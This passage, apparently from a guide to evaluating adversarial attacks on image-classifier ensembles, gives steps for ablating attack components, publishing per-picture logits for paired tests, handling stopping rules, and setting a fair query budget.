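8. **Test the new components.** Replace one at a time, and run all the combinations if there are only two or three. Retune the weights whenever a change alters the size of a model's gradient.
9. **Publish the results for each picture.** Include every member's logits on the final picture, from which readers can calculate success under other rules and run a paired test. An attack that stopped as soon as it met one rule may do worse under another, so rerun it with the new stopping rule before ranking attacks that way.

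For two models and 1,000 test pictures, a limit of 1,000 evaluations per picture allows up to 500 joint steps on each picture and at most a million evaluations per attack. If that is too much computation, the evaluator can lower the limit for every attack. The comparison is still fair, but it applies only to attackers with the reduced amount of computation.
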